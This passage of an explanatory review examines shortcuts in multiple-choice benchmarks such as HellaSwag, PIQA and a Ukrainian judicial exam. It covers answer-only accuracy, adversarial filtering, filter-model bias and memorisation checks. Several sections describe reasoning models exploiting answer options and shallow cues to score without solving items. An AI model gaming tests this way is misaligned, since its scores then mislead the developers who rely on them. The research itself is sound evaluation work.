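However, the length of a HellaSwag ending does not seem to indicate whether it is correct. Llama's scores of 72%, 59% and 62% overall imply that the correct ending is the longest in roughly a quarter of items, as expected by chance. A preference for long endings therefore helps on some items and hurts on others, which makes the score noisier.

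### PIQA and Global PIQA

Three of SWAG's makers and two colleagues released PIQA, a test of physical common sense, in 2020. Each item gives a practical goal and two solutions, only one of which works. In an invented example, the goal is to stop a door from squeaking. The correct solution is to rub candle wax on the hinges, and the distractor is to rub it on the handle.

More than 350 researchers extended the PIQA format to over 100 languages in *Global PIQA* (2025). The organisers asked writers to make the two solutions as similar as possible and to avoid absurd wrong answers. They also dropped items whose solutions differed in length by more than 25 bytes, adjusted for language, where enough items remained. Sixteen of the 146 groups of writers used language models to draft items, but had to reject most of the drafts. The two groups that reported figures kept 14.6% and 22.0%.

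Chizhov and colleagues built an audit tool called BenCheck and applied it to both tests, along with HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The table gives one model's accuracy with and without the context. The last column shows how much of its advantage over chance remained when the context was missing.

| Test | Chance level | With context | Without context | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79% | 65% | 74% |
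| PIQA | 50% | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| Global PIQA | 50% | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 59% | 50% | none |

PIQA therefore has much the same problem as HellaSwag, even though people wrote its distractors. Part of the reason may be that many practical suggestions are sensible or foolish whatever the goal. If the distractor for the squeaking door were "coat the hinges in honey", a model could reject it without knowing that the door squeaked. That would still take some knowledge of honey and hinges, so PIQA's answer-only accuracy may partly reflect physical common sense.

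Global PIQA's writing rules do not seem to have solved the problem, but the evidence is weak. The official set has only 100 items per language, so the difference between 85% and 80% in English is five items. Two solutions can also be similar in wording and length even when only one is sensible.

The model's score on WinoGrande fell to chance without the sentence because the options are usually single words or names. The names "Robert" and "Samuel" don't suggest which person has less time to get ready for school, and options this short can't contain grammatical mistakes or impossible events. But this doesn't make WinoGrande a good measure of the model's common sense, since the model scored only nine points above chance even with the full sentence.

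Language errors also affected scores on these tests. Gemma 3 12B did better on PIQA and Global PIQA items when the distractor had errors. It also did better when the key had errors, perhaps because many items have errors in both options. On WinoGrande, errors in the context made the task harder.

### Clues that replace the question

Balepur and colleagues designed BenchMarker to distinguish shortcuts in the options from cases where a model works out the missing question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer each item without seeing its question, then guess the question. A language model compares their guesses with the original question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer but guess a different question.

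This makes a large difference on some tests, such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its share of suspect items fell from 83% to 6%. On HellaSwag, 31% of items still had a shortcut, but ten language models given the full text scored lower on those items (74%) than on the others (79%). On PIQA, the scores were 86% on shortcut items and 92% on the others. A clue that helps a model without the context therefore does not necessarily raise its score when the context is present.

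Every HellaSwag item in the sample also broke at least two of BenchMarker's 19 writing rules, and the average item broke about eight. These counts probably overstate the problem, because some of the rules concern how clearly a question is worded, and HellaSwag items are unfinished passages with no question. The rules about plausible distractors, grammar and having one right answer are more relevant.

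### GoldenSwag and the cost of cleaning

Chizhov and colleagues also selected the validation items that they considered sound. PleIAs' *GoldenSwag*, which the French company released in April 2025, contains 1,525 items, or 15% of the original set. The researchers used Claude's annotations to remove items with:

- language errors in any part, or a nonsensical context or key
- a doubtful key, another option that fitted equally well, or no plausible option
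- ethical problems
- large differences in length between options, with a stricter limit when the key was the longest

Finally, they removed the items that at least seven of the ten models had solved without the context.

Small models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and large models did better. Without the context, the small models scored below chance. This is partly a direct result of the filter, which removed items where the models preferred the correct option from the options alone and kept items where they preferred a wrong one. The researchers tested the same ten models they had used for filtering, so the low scores do not show that other models would find no clues in the options.

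Balepur and colleagues checked GoldenSwag with BenchMarker, which uses other models. The share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with shortcuts rose from 31% to 34%. Grammatical mismatches between the context and the options also increased, from 68% to 79%. The stricter limit on long keys may also have added a small clue, because it makes the longest option less likely to be right.

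The cleaning also changed what the test covers. Claude had marked 95.7% of the contexts from video captions as ungrammatical, so at most about 140 of the remaining items can come from captions. The rest come from how-to articles. GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so it did not cause the errors in the contexts, although Chizhov and colleagues attributed them to GPT in the first version of their paper. Many caption contexts stop mid-sentence, where the ending is supposed to begin, and Claude may have counted that as an error.

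### HellaSwag-Pro: new questions from old items

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 12,000-item Chinese version of HellaSwag and then varied the questions in both Chinese and English. Alibaba's Qwen-Max wrote the Chinese contexts and ten possible endings for each. It rated each ending out of ten and selected one correct ending and five wrong ones with high ratings. People then chose the final four endings. Because the same model wrote the correct and wrong endings, differences between human and machine writing could no longer give away the answer.

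The first Chinese set was much easier for language models than the English one, so the researchers added a form of adversarial filtering. A language model rewrote wrong endings to make them more tempting, and several other models answered the revised items. A new ending replaced the old one if it misled these models, unless people also found it too hard to reject. The researchers repeated this until the Chinese test was about as hard as the English one, changing 2,451 items.

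They then turned 1,600 Chinese and English items into 11,200 variants of seven kinds. One kind makes a small change to the context so that a former distractor becomes the correct answer, much like a mirrored pair. Another asks which context would lead to a given ending, which requires new distractors. Qwen-Max's accuracy on the English items fell from 87.6% on the originals to 62.6% on the variants, while people scored about 96% on both.

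Some of that drop reflects flaws in HellaSwag's old distractors. In one English item, a woman bends down to grab a barbell, and the key is that she lifts it over her head. The negated version asks what she "will not" do, and the new key is "swings and lands in her arms", a garbled former distractor. Models averaged 9% on negated items, far below chance. A model that ignored "not" would keep choosing the old key, which is now wrong, but even a model that handled the negation correctly would have to choose a garbled ending over a fluent one.

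### A signal for developers

In April 2025, Chizhov and colleagues wrote that nobody should use HellaSwag for evaluation in its current state. In the revised paper, they concede that the benchmark can still give developers a useful engineering signal. A developer comparing two versions of a small model may only need a score that improves steadily as the model learns. HellaSwag can provide one even if much of the improvement comes from recognising natural English.

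Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, studied what makes such a signal useful, looking for scores that rise during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently from one stage to the next. A test can meet all three conditions without measuring common sense. In experiments with 26 models of two billion parameters each, likelihood scoring generally gave a better signal than letter scoring, though letter scoring became more competitive for larger models. Using several prompts and five solved examples helped for both the two-billion-parameter models and the larger ones.

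A steady signal can still lead to the wrong decision. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in the text collection used to train them. They ran the same tasks under two evaluation set-ups. One used likelihood scoring and counted right answers. The other used answer letters, measured the probability of the right answer, and combined the task scores differently. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the collection that came first in one came last in the other.

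## Large language models given the options but not the question

BERT could answer most of SWAG from the endings alone, but only after training on thousands of items with the correct ending marked. That training can teach a model how a particular test's distractors tend to be worded. A model that only receives a prompt has no such training, apart from a few solved examples and any copies of the test in its training data. It still often beats chance without the question, so there must be another explanation.

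Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, both by prompting it with only the options and by training it on them. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, the model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Training taught the model to use clues it had missed when prompted.

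### Three explanations tested in 2024

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues prompted four models with only the options from HellaSwag and two tests made from exam questions, ARC (school science) and MMLU (57 subjects). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%, about 33 points above that baseline.

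The researchers first checked whether the models had memorised the answers. They gave each model the question with four copies of the correct answer, four empty options, or no options at all, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Across all the models and tests, accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly. This makes memorised letters an unlikely explanation, but a model could still recognise the text of a correct answer it had seen elsewhere.

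The second possibility was that the models compared the options. To test this, the researchers showed a model one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. If the model called three options true, including the correct one, it earned a third of a point, the expected score from guessing among the three. If it called all four false, it earned a quarter.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all four options together than when they judged each one separately as true or false, which suggests that they were comparing the options. But if a model finds two options plausible, true-or-false replies don't show whether it finds one much more plausible than the other. Some of the advantage of seeing all four could therefore come from ranking them by plausibility, which doesn't require any clue in how the options relate to one another.

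On HellaSwag, Llama 2 again did better with the full list, while Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single endings. The researchers suggest that long lists of endings may have confused these two models. Their results also fit the earlier evidence that an ending can look wrong by itself.

The third explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy was close to that of the ordinary answer-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and three of the four models did better on HellaSwag with this method. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions were useful.

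The researchers then read 50 of Llama 2's correct ARC answers and 50 of its incorrect ones. Among the correct answers, 43 came with an invented question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions (about 18) had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions invented for the incorrect answers matched the original. A person who answered the invented questions that made sense but differed from the original scored 29.3%, only slightly above chance. Guessing the question therefore explains some of the successes, but probably not most.

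### What reasoning adds

Later models can reason at length before they answer, which might make them better at exploiting the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level test. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options.

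Reasoning also brought only modest gains when models saw the options without the question. On ARC, it raised GPT-5 Mini's answer-only accuracy from 46.4% to 52.9% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 43.3% to 44.4%. GPT-5 scored highest, at 55.7%. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy only slightly more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) similarly found that step-by-step reasoning helped a model on law questions but made no clear difference when the question was missing.

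The options often fit more than one question. In one ARC item, the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, then chose trees because questions about renewable resources seemed more common. The guess was sensible, but more reasoning could not have shown which question the examiner had asked.

This can't be the whole explanation, because longer reasoning also made no significant difference when models were given the question. Many of these questions probably need only a little reasoning, so most of the benefit comes early.

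The researchers also read 180 reasoning traces, the text that models produce before an answer, from ARC items without their questions. They found five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false
- looking for patterns, such as three options of the same kind
- guessing the missing question
- using a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

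Shallow cues were more common in traces that led to a wrong answer. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

These traces may not show how the models chose. A model could settle on an option because of a cue it never mentions, then write a reasonable argument for it. In one of several checks the researchers ran, GPT-5 correctly identified a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. This shows that the argument supports the answer, but not that it produced the answer, so the researchers treat the traces as soft evidence.

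A stronger check is to change the options and see whether the answer changes as the trace suggests it should. One question asked which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because the other things belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, and Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. This is only one item, but it shows how a test maker could use a trace to find and remove a clue.

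### Seeing the options before or after reasoning

Options can also help a model that has the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models with and without options, using questions with answers such as numbers and formulas that a program could check. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

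Some of that gain is just luck, since a model that can't solve a problem can still guess. The researchers therefore calculated how much better a model did than if it had solved what it could without the options and guessed the rest. With k options, accuracy A_MC with options and accuracy A_FT without them, the extra accuracy is

$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of four-option questions without seeing the options. Guessing at random on the other 40% would raise its expected score to 70%. If it scores 90% with the options, E is the difference, 20 points. Nearly every model in the study had a positive E, and it was generally larger for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

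Models can work out an answer, find that it isn't listed and choose the closest option. This explained only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. Models can also substitute each option into an equation, which is a legitimate exam technique but easier than solving it.

Raman and colleagues recommend letting a model reason from the question alone, then showing it the options and asking for a letter immediately. They found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options if the model did all its reasoning before seeing the options. However, some reasoning models always reason before they reply, so they can still reason about the options in the second step.

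This method suits mathematics problems better than stories. A model can solve an equation without the options, but it can't predict which of a story's many possible endings will be listed, so on HellaSwag it has to compare the endings it is given.

The researchers also had models reason about the options without seeing the question. The options revealed the most about the correct answers in ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, where chance is 50%.

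In another version, "No other option is correct" replaced the key in a quarter of the four-option questions and a distractor in the rest. Without the question, this cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3, partly by misleading the reasoning models. They chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because a list with no question looked like a trick. The options in HellaSwag and PIQA still revealed a good deal about the answers. Even when models have the question, such an option does not always stop them from picking the most plausible wrong answer. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answers from mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had reliably solved before.

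### When a high answer-only score is a defect

A high answer-only score can have at least four causes, and whether each is a defect depends on what the test is for.

| Why the model is right without the context | Is it a defect? |
|---|---|
| Keys and distractors differ in style | Yes, because recognising style is not common sense |
| A distractor is implausible in any context | Yes, if the test is about what follows from a situation, but not if it is about what is possible |
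| The options reveal the missing context | Yes, if the test is about understanding the context, but less so if it is about general knowledge |
| The model has seen the item or its source text | Yes, for that model, even if the item is well written |

The third cause is hard to avoid in tests like HellaSwag, because a generator wrote the distractors for the same context as the key. Endings about tiles and roofing reveal that someone is working on a roof. A model that infers this and then picks the most sensible ending has used common sense, but it hasn't shown that it can follow the details of a passage.

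BenchMarker has models guess the missing question, to distinguish those that infer it from the options from those that use shortcuts. It found shortcuts in 23% of items from SocialIQA, a test about social situations. Its judgements agreed with a person's on 82% of a sample from 12 tests. HellaSwag may be harder to judge, because a model could guess the scene correctly but miss the details of a long context, and BenchMarker could then count a reasonable inference as a shortcut.

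To check for possible recall, BenchMarker searches the web for each question together with its answer. It found nearly half of TruthfulQA but almost none of HellaSwag. But it ignores pages that contain only the relevant information, so it might not flag the WikiHow articles that HellaSwag took its endings from.

Defective items don't always change how models rank. When Balepur and colleagues removed the items with shortcuts from all 12 tests, the ranking of ten models stayed the same, but removing badly written items moved some models by up to two places. The ten models differed widely in ability, though, and shortcuts could matter more when comparing similar models.

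### What answer-only scores can prove

A high answer-only score shows that the context wasn't necessary for many of the answers, but not that a model ignores the context when it has it. In an invented item, a cyclist reaches a red light, and the options are that he stops or that he rides across the junction. A model may prefer stopping even without the context, because stopping is safer. An experimenter can test whether the model uses the context by changing the light to green and seeing whether the answer changes.

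Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used altered contexts to study natural language inference and concluded that models don't ignore the context. They studied particular models and datasets, so their result doesn't prove that every later model uses the context.

A score at chance level doesn't prove that a test is free of artifacts either. In the SNLI items that Feng and colleagues altered, for example, the premise revealed the label, but a model that saw only the hypothesis could not detect this.

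Prompting a model with only the options can also miss clues in them. Small models had scored below chance when prompted this way on GoldenSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original HellaSwag. The correct answers and distractors therefore still differed in ways that a model could learn. GoldenSwag's filter may even have added a pattern by favouring items in which the most natural-sounding option was wrong.

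### Asking for an answer without options

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options, which removes any clues they contain. In their method, called answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer.

They first tried it on MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can check free-form answers. They measured each grading method's agreement with the program's results using Scott's π, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

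| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of each option | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher, with a reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher, with a reference answer | 0.98 |

A small model with the reference answer graded answers better than a much larger one without it. The comparison between answer matching and multiple choice is less even, because the standard for both was whether the model's free answer was right. Answer matching grades that answer, while multiple choice grades a different response to an easier task. The low figure of 0.26 shows that multiple choice is a poor substitute for free answers, but it doesn't show that multiple choice fails to measure the ability to recognise a correct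 answer.

The researchers then graded free answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best models for answer matching agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Without the options, some models changed places in the rankings, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when there were no options to discuss.

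These results cover only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had one correct answer. Selecting them removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and mathematics. The researchers say their findings do not apply to questions with several correct answers unless the test lists those answers. They did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers given at once.

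Most commonsense tests about stories and everyday events would fail this selection. In the SWAG item about a woman who sits down at a piano, the reference answer is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Adjusting the bench, opening her music or waiting for the applause to stop would also be sensible, but a matcher would mark all three wrong. No list of references could cover every good ending. A judge without a reference would have to decide which endings are plausible, and that is the ability the test is supposed to measure.

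A model that writes its own ending could also avoid the difficult part with "She smiles", which fits almost any context and which a lenient judge would have to accept. Multiple choice at least forces the model to reject particular wrong endings. Answer matching is better suited to tests like WinoGrande, where the answer is one of two nouns in the sentence, but removing the options there would change little because the model can still find both nouns in the text.

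*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes a compromise in which many questions share one pool of answers. A program can still grade the result, but a model no longer gets a short list of options for each question. The method also measures how much the accompanying text contributes, by asking the same questions without it and calculating the share of accuracy lost. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, is a loss of 75%. A shared pool of story endings would bring back the problem of false negatives, since an ending such as "She smiles at the camera" could suit dozens of stories. People would then have to check each ending against many stories instead of one.

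## Tests filtered with one model and given to others

SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande each used one filter for the finished test. Apart from a small comparison of BERT-Base and BERT-Large on HellaSwag's how-to endings, their results don't show which items a different filter would have kept. Later researchers compared filters directly and found that a stronger filter model makes a test harder for almost every model, but that the ranking of the models depends on which one did the filtering. In one case, a much stronger model could still answer half of the remaining items using only the answer options.

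### Eighteen filters for the same tests

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied AFLite to four existing tests. Two were multiple-choice commonsense tests, SocialIQA and Cosmos QA, which asks about short personal stories. The other two were the natural language inference collections SNLI and MultiNLI. The paper filtered each test with 18 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa.

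AFLite normally trains its simple classifiers on the same set of items it filters. Phang and colleagues wanted to filter only the items used for testing, so they trained the classifiers on training items and applied them to the validation items. In each round, they deleted every validation item that at least 75% of the classifiers answered correctly. For most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the items.

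They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set, using a fresh copy of each model trained on the full training data. A tested model and the filter model of the same name therefore had the same pretraining (the initial, general training on text) but different final training.

Stronger filter models generally led to lower scores. On the full MultiNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45% (chance is about 33%). Most models stayed well above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Phang and colleagues suggest that these two tests were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers could identify fewer easy items.

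Unlike the others, the weakest models scored slightly higher on three of the tests as the filter model got stronger. A weak filter model may rely on crude rules, so that AFLite keeps the items on which those rules fail, and other weak models get those items wrong too. A stronger filter model answers some of those items correctly, so AFLite deletes them.

People also agreed less on the labels of the surviving items. Five crowd workers had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI item, and at least three had to agree, so average agreement could not fall below 60%. It was about 88% on the full sets and 73% on the items that survived the strongest filter. The lower agreement could mean that those items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but it doesn't show which. The two commonsense tests had no such labels to check.

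### Why the rankings changed

The ranking of the models changed from one filter to the next. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that did well on the full test still tended to do well on the filtered ones. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong filters distorted the ranking much more.

Phang and colleagues suggest this may mean that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models. They also suggest that some instability is to be expected, because a strong filter leaves mostly items that are hard for every model. Models then answer many of these items at close to chance level, so luck has more influence on the ranking.

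A rough calculation supports the explanation based on luck. With the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the inference tests, so the average gap between neighbours in the ranking was at most 0.6 points. On a set of 1,000 items, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about three points, so many neighbours could change places by chance. A larger test would reduce the problem.

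But when the filter model and the tested model had the same pretraining, almost every tested model fell several places from its rank on the full test, and none rose. Luck doesn't explain this, because random changes in rank would have moved low-ranked models up about as often as they moved high-ranked ones down. A larger test would not remove this penalty, because it comes from the choice of items.

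BERT-Large was HellaSwag's filter model, so because of this penalty, its low score in 2019 probably exaggerated how hard the test was for other models of similar ability. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to measure a test's difficulty.

They found signs of the same penalty in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, that model was RoBERTa-Large. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. This evidence is weaker than that from the filtering experiments because Adversarial NLI targeted only two models.

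### Rewarding models for being different

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that filtering can reward models that are "different without being better". A new model can do well on a filtered test by making fewer mistakes than the model used to filter it, or just by making different ones.

Suppose a test maker starts with 1,000 items and keeps only the 200 that the filter model gets wrong. The table gives invented results for three models.

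| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors on the 200 kept | Score on all | Score on kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Better model with similar weaknesses | 100 | 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Equally good model with unrelated weaknesses | 200 | 40 | 80% | 80% |

The model with unrelated weaknesses makes twice as many errors as the better model on the full set, but beats it by 30 points on the filtered set because most of its errors are on items that the test maker deleted. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could aim for this result by avoiding the filter model's pretraining text, which would make the new model less likely to share the filter model's mistakes.

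They also object that filtering can remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model handles negation well, few items about negation remain, and a new model that fails at negation loses few points. They would rather improve how people write and check items, and make tests large enough to detect small differences between good models.

The results on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA suggest that the incentive is real but limited, since weaker models didn't usually outrank better ones by being different from the filter model. The risk is greatest when a test compares models of similar ability and one of them is closely related to the filter model. Samuel Bowman worked on both papers, so they are not entirely independent assessments of filtering.

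### Filtering with a panel of models

Filtering with several models should make a test depend less on any one of them. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied tests whose makers had a panel of models attempt every item and kept the items that few models solved.

A panel member's vote cannot raise its score on the resulting test. Suppose a panel has four members and the test maker keeps an item if fewer than two of them solve it. A member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the item. The test maker then deletes the item if the member solves it and keeps it if the member fails. So of the items its vote decides, the test contains only those it got wrong.

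This penalty was smaller on larger panels. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, models scored 4.07 points lower when they were on a panel of eight than when an outside model replaced them, and 0.39 points lower with a panel of 96. The penalty also extended to answers that were not used as votes. Members of an eight-model panel still lost 1.24 points when Li filtered with their answers to one version of the prompts and scored their answers to another.

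When four of the panel's eight models came from one family, other models from that family scored about 0.66 points lower than with a more varied panel. Adding models to the panel therefore helps less if many of them are related.

MMLU-Pro, for example, excludes MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and four of those eight models belonged to Meta's Llama 2 family. Li compared how 75 models ranked on the remaining MMLU questions with how they ranked on all the MMLU questions. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 switched order, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of the same size. Most of these switches involved models that scored close to chance. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, only 7 of 595 pairs switched order, which is no more than random selection would produce.

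Li then added 79 models that other developers had built from the filter models. This produced 36 reversals too large to explain by chance, and in every one, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. The rankings therefore seem to be unstable both because scores near chance are noisy and because relatives of the filter models are at a disadvantage. However, a later review also removed questions from MMLU-Pro, and the published data don't separate those from the ones the panel removed.

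### A filtered examination for judges

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Volodymyr Ovcharov, August 2026) tests whether filtering out answer-only clues for one model also removes them for others. It covers law rather than common sense, but few studies of commonsense tests address the question so directly. Its 11,990 items come from an examination for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts, and each has four options and an official key.

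One question asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. In English, the options are roughly as follows:

| Option | Status |
|---|---|
| Exercise property rights in the results of intellectual work | distractor |
| Dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name | distractor |
| Perform minor everyday transactions | key |
| Perform various everyday transactions | distractor |

"Minor everyday transactions" is the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, while "various everyday transactions" is not a legal phrase. Someone who knows the code could recognise the correct answer without reading the question. Simpler clues help little in this examination. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and the best rule based on length or position scores 30.1%.

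Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the filter model:

1. Show Haiku the four options in a random order, without the question, and ask for a letter.
2. Do this eight times for each item.
3. Reject the item if Haiku picks the key five or more times, or if fewer than six of its replies contain a readable letter.

Haiku was right in 38.3% of all its attempts. It got 1,419 items right all eight times, whereas random guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one item in the whole set. Guessing would pick the correct answer at least five times out of eight on only 2.7% of items. The filter rejected about a third of the items and kept 8,128.

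On the items that remained, Haiku's accuracy without the questions was 20.4%, below the chance level of 25%. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% under the same conditions. In November 2026, Ovcharov added more models, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, so the failure was not specific to OpenAI's model.

Even so, the filter had removed items with clues that other models could use. On a sample of 200 rejected items, eleven of the first twelve held-out models scored between 52% and 79% when given only the answer options. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%, so the filter had removed many of the items that model could answer most easily this way, but had left plenty of others.

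A difference in legal knowledge probably explains much of this. With the question included, GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% of a sample of the surviving items correctly and Haiku 57.5%. A filter model can reject only the items on which it can identify the key, and GPT-5.6 could presumably identify accurate statements of law that Haiku could not.

Models that resembled Haiku also seemed to lose more accuracy from the filtering. When shown only the options, ten of the twelve held-out models chose the same one as Haiku between 42% and 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were unrelated. GPT-5.6 matched Haiku's choice only 35% of the time and lost less accuracy than most of the others. This fits the penalty for shared pretraining that Phang and colleagues found, but the relationship between similarity to Haiku and lost accuracy is only moderate without Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly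 used the options.

Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will remain. This should reduce the influence of any one model's biases, but it may not protect a test against a later model with more knowledge than any of the models used to filter it.

### Separating position habits from clues

A model can beat chance without using the content of the options. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% when given the surviving items without their questions, higher than most of the stronger models. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A is the correct answer more often than any other letter.

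To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated the score that each model would get from its position habit alone. Let q_j be the share of a model's answers that fall on position j, and k_j the share of items whose key is there. If the model's choice has nothing to do with the content of the options, its expected accuracy is

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j k_j$$

Llama's answers were 92% A, 0% B, 7% C and 1% D. The keys were 29.0% A, 24.5% B, 24.1% C and 22.3% D. The calculation is

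$$0.92 \times 0.290 + 0 \times 0.245 + 0.07 \times 0.241 + 0.01 \times 0.223 \approx 0.286$$

With unrounded figures, the result is 28.7%, so only half a percentage point of Llama's score could come from anything it learned from the options.

| Model | Options only | Position habit alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
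| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the filter model | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Of the 18 held-out models, only the first four in the table gained much from the options. The other 14 scored within about three points of what their position habit alone would give, so the filter worked against most of the models.

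Another method removes the effect of position without any need to know where the keys usually are. The experimenter presents each item four times, with the key in a different position each time, and leaves the distractors in the same relative order. If a model ignores the content of the options, it chooses position j with the same probability q_j wherever the key is. Its accuracy with the key in position j is then also q_j. Since the model always chooses one of the four positions, the four accuracies add up to

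$$q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 = 1$$

If a model chooses answers only by position, its accuracies with the correct answer at A, B, C and D average 25%, however strong its bias. A model with Llama's bias would score 92% with the correct answer at A, 0% at B, 7% at C and 1% at D. If the average is clearly above 25%, the model must be using the content.

Ovcharov ran this experiment with three models on 400 of the surviving items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, which shows a strong position bias. It averaged 35.7% across the four positions, above the 25% that position bias alone would give, so it also used the content of the options. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is not clearly different from chance.

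The wording of the prompt made little difference to these results. Across five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.6 scored between 46.3% and 52.4% without seeing the question. One version left out the word "legal" and another described the task as guessing.

### Could the models have memorised the examination?

Ukraine's judicial commission published the questions and keys in July 2024, before developers trained the strongest models in the study, so those models might have recognised the keys from seeing the examination in training. Ovcharov looked for evidence of this in several ways.

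One test used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data reportedly end in October 2023. It scored only 1.2 points above what it would get from its habit of favoring certain answer positions. That would be expected if the other models succeeded from memory, but GPT-4o is also weaker and may just have known less law.

A more direct check was to hide one distractor and ask a model to reproduce it. Examiners make up the wording of distractors, so a model can't work it out from knowledge of the law. On 406 items, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden distractor almost word for word 8.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 6.4%. The rate for GPT-4o was 1.0%, but it refused most of the requests.

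The models therefore probably had some exposure to the examination. But they were no better at answering from the options alone on items whose distractors they could reproduce. Gemini's accuracy was 3.3 points lower on those items, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so memory could still have helped moderately.

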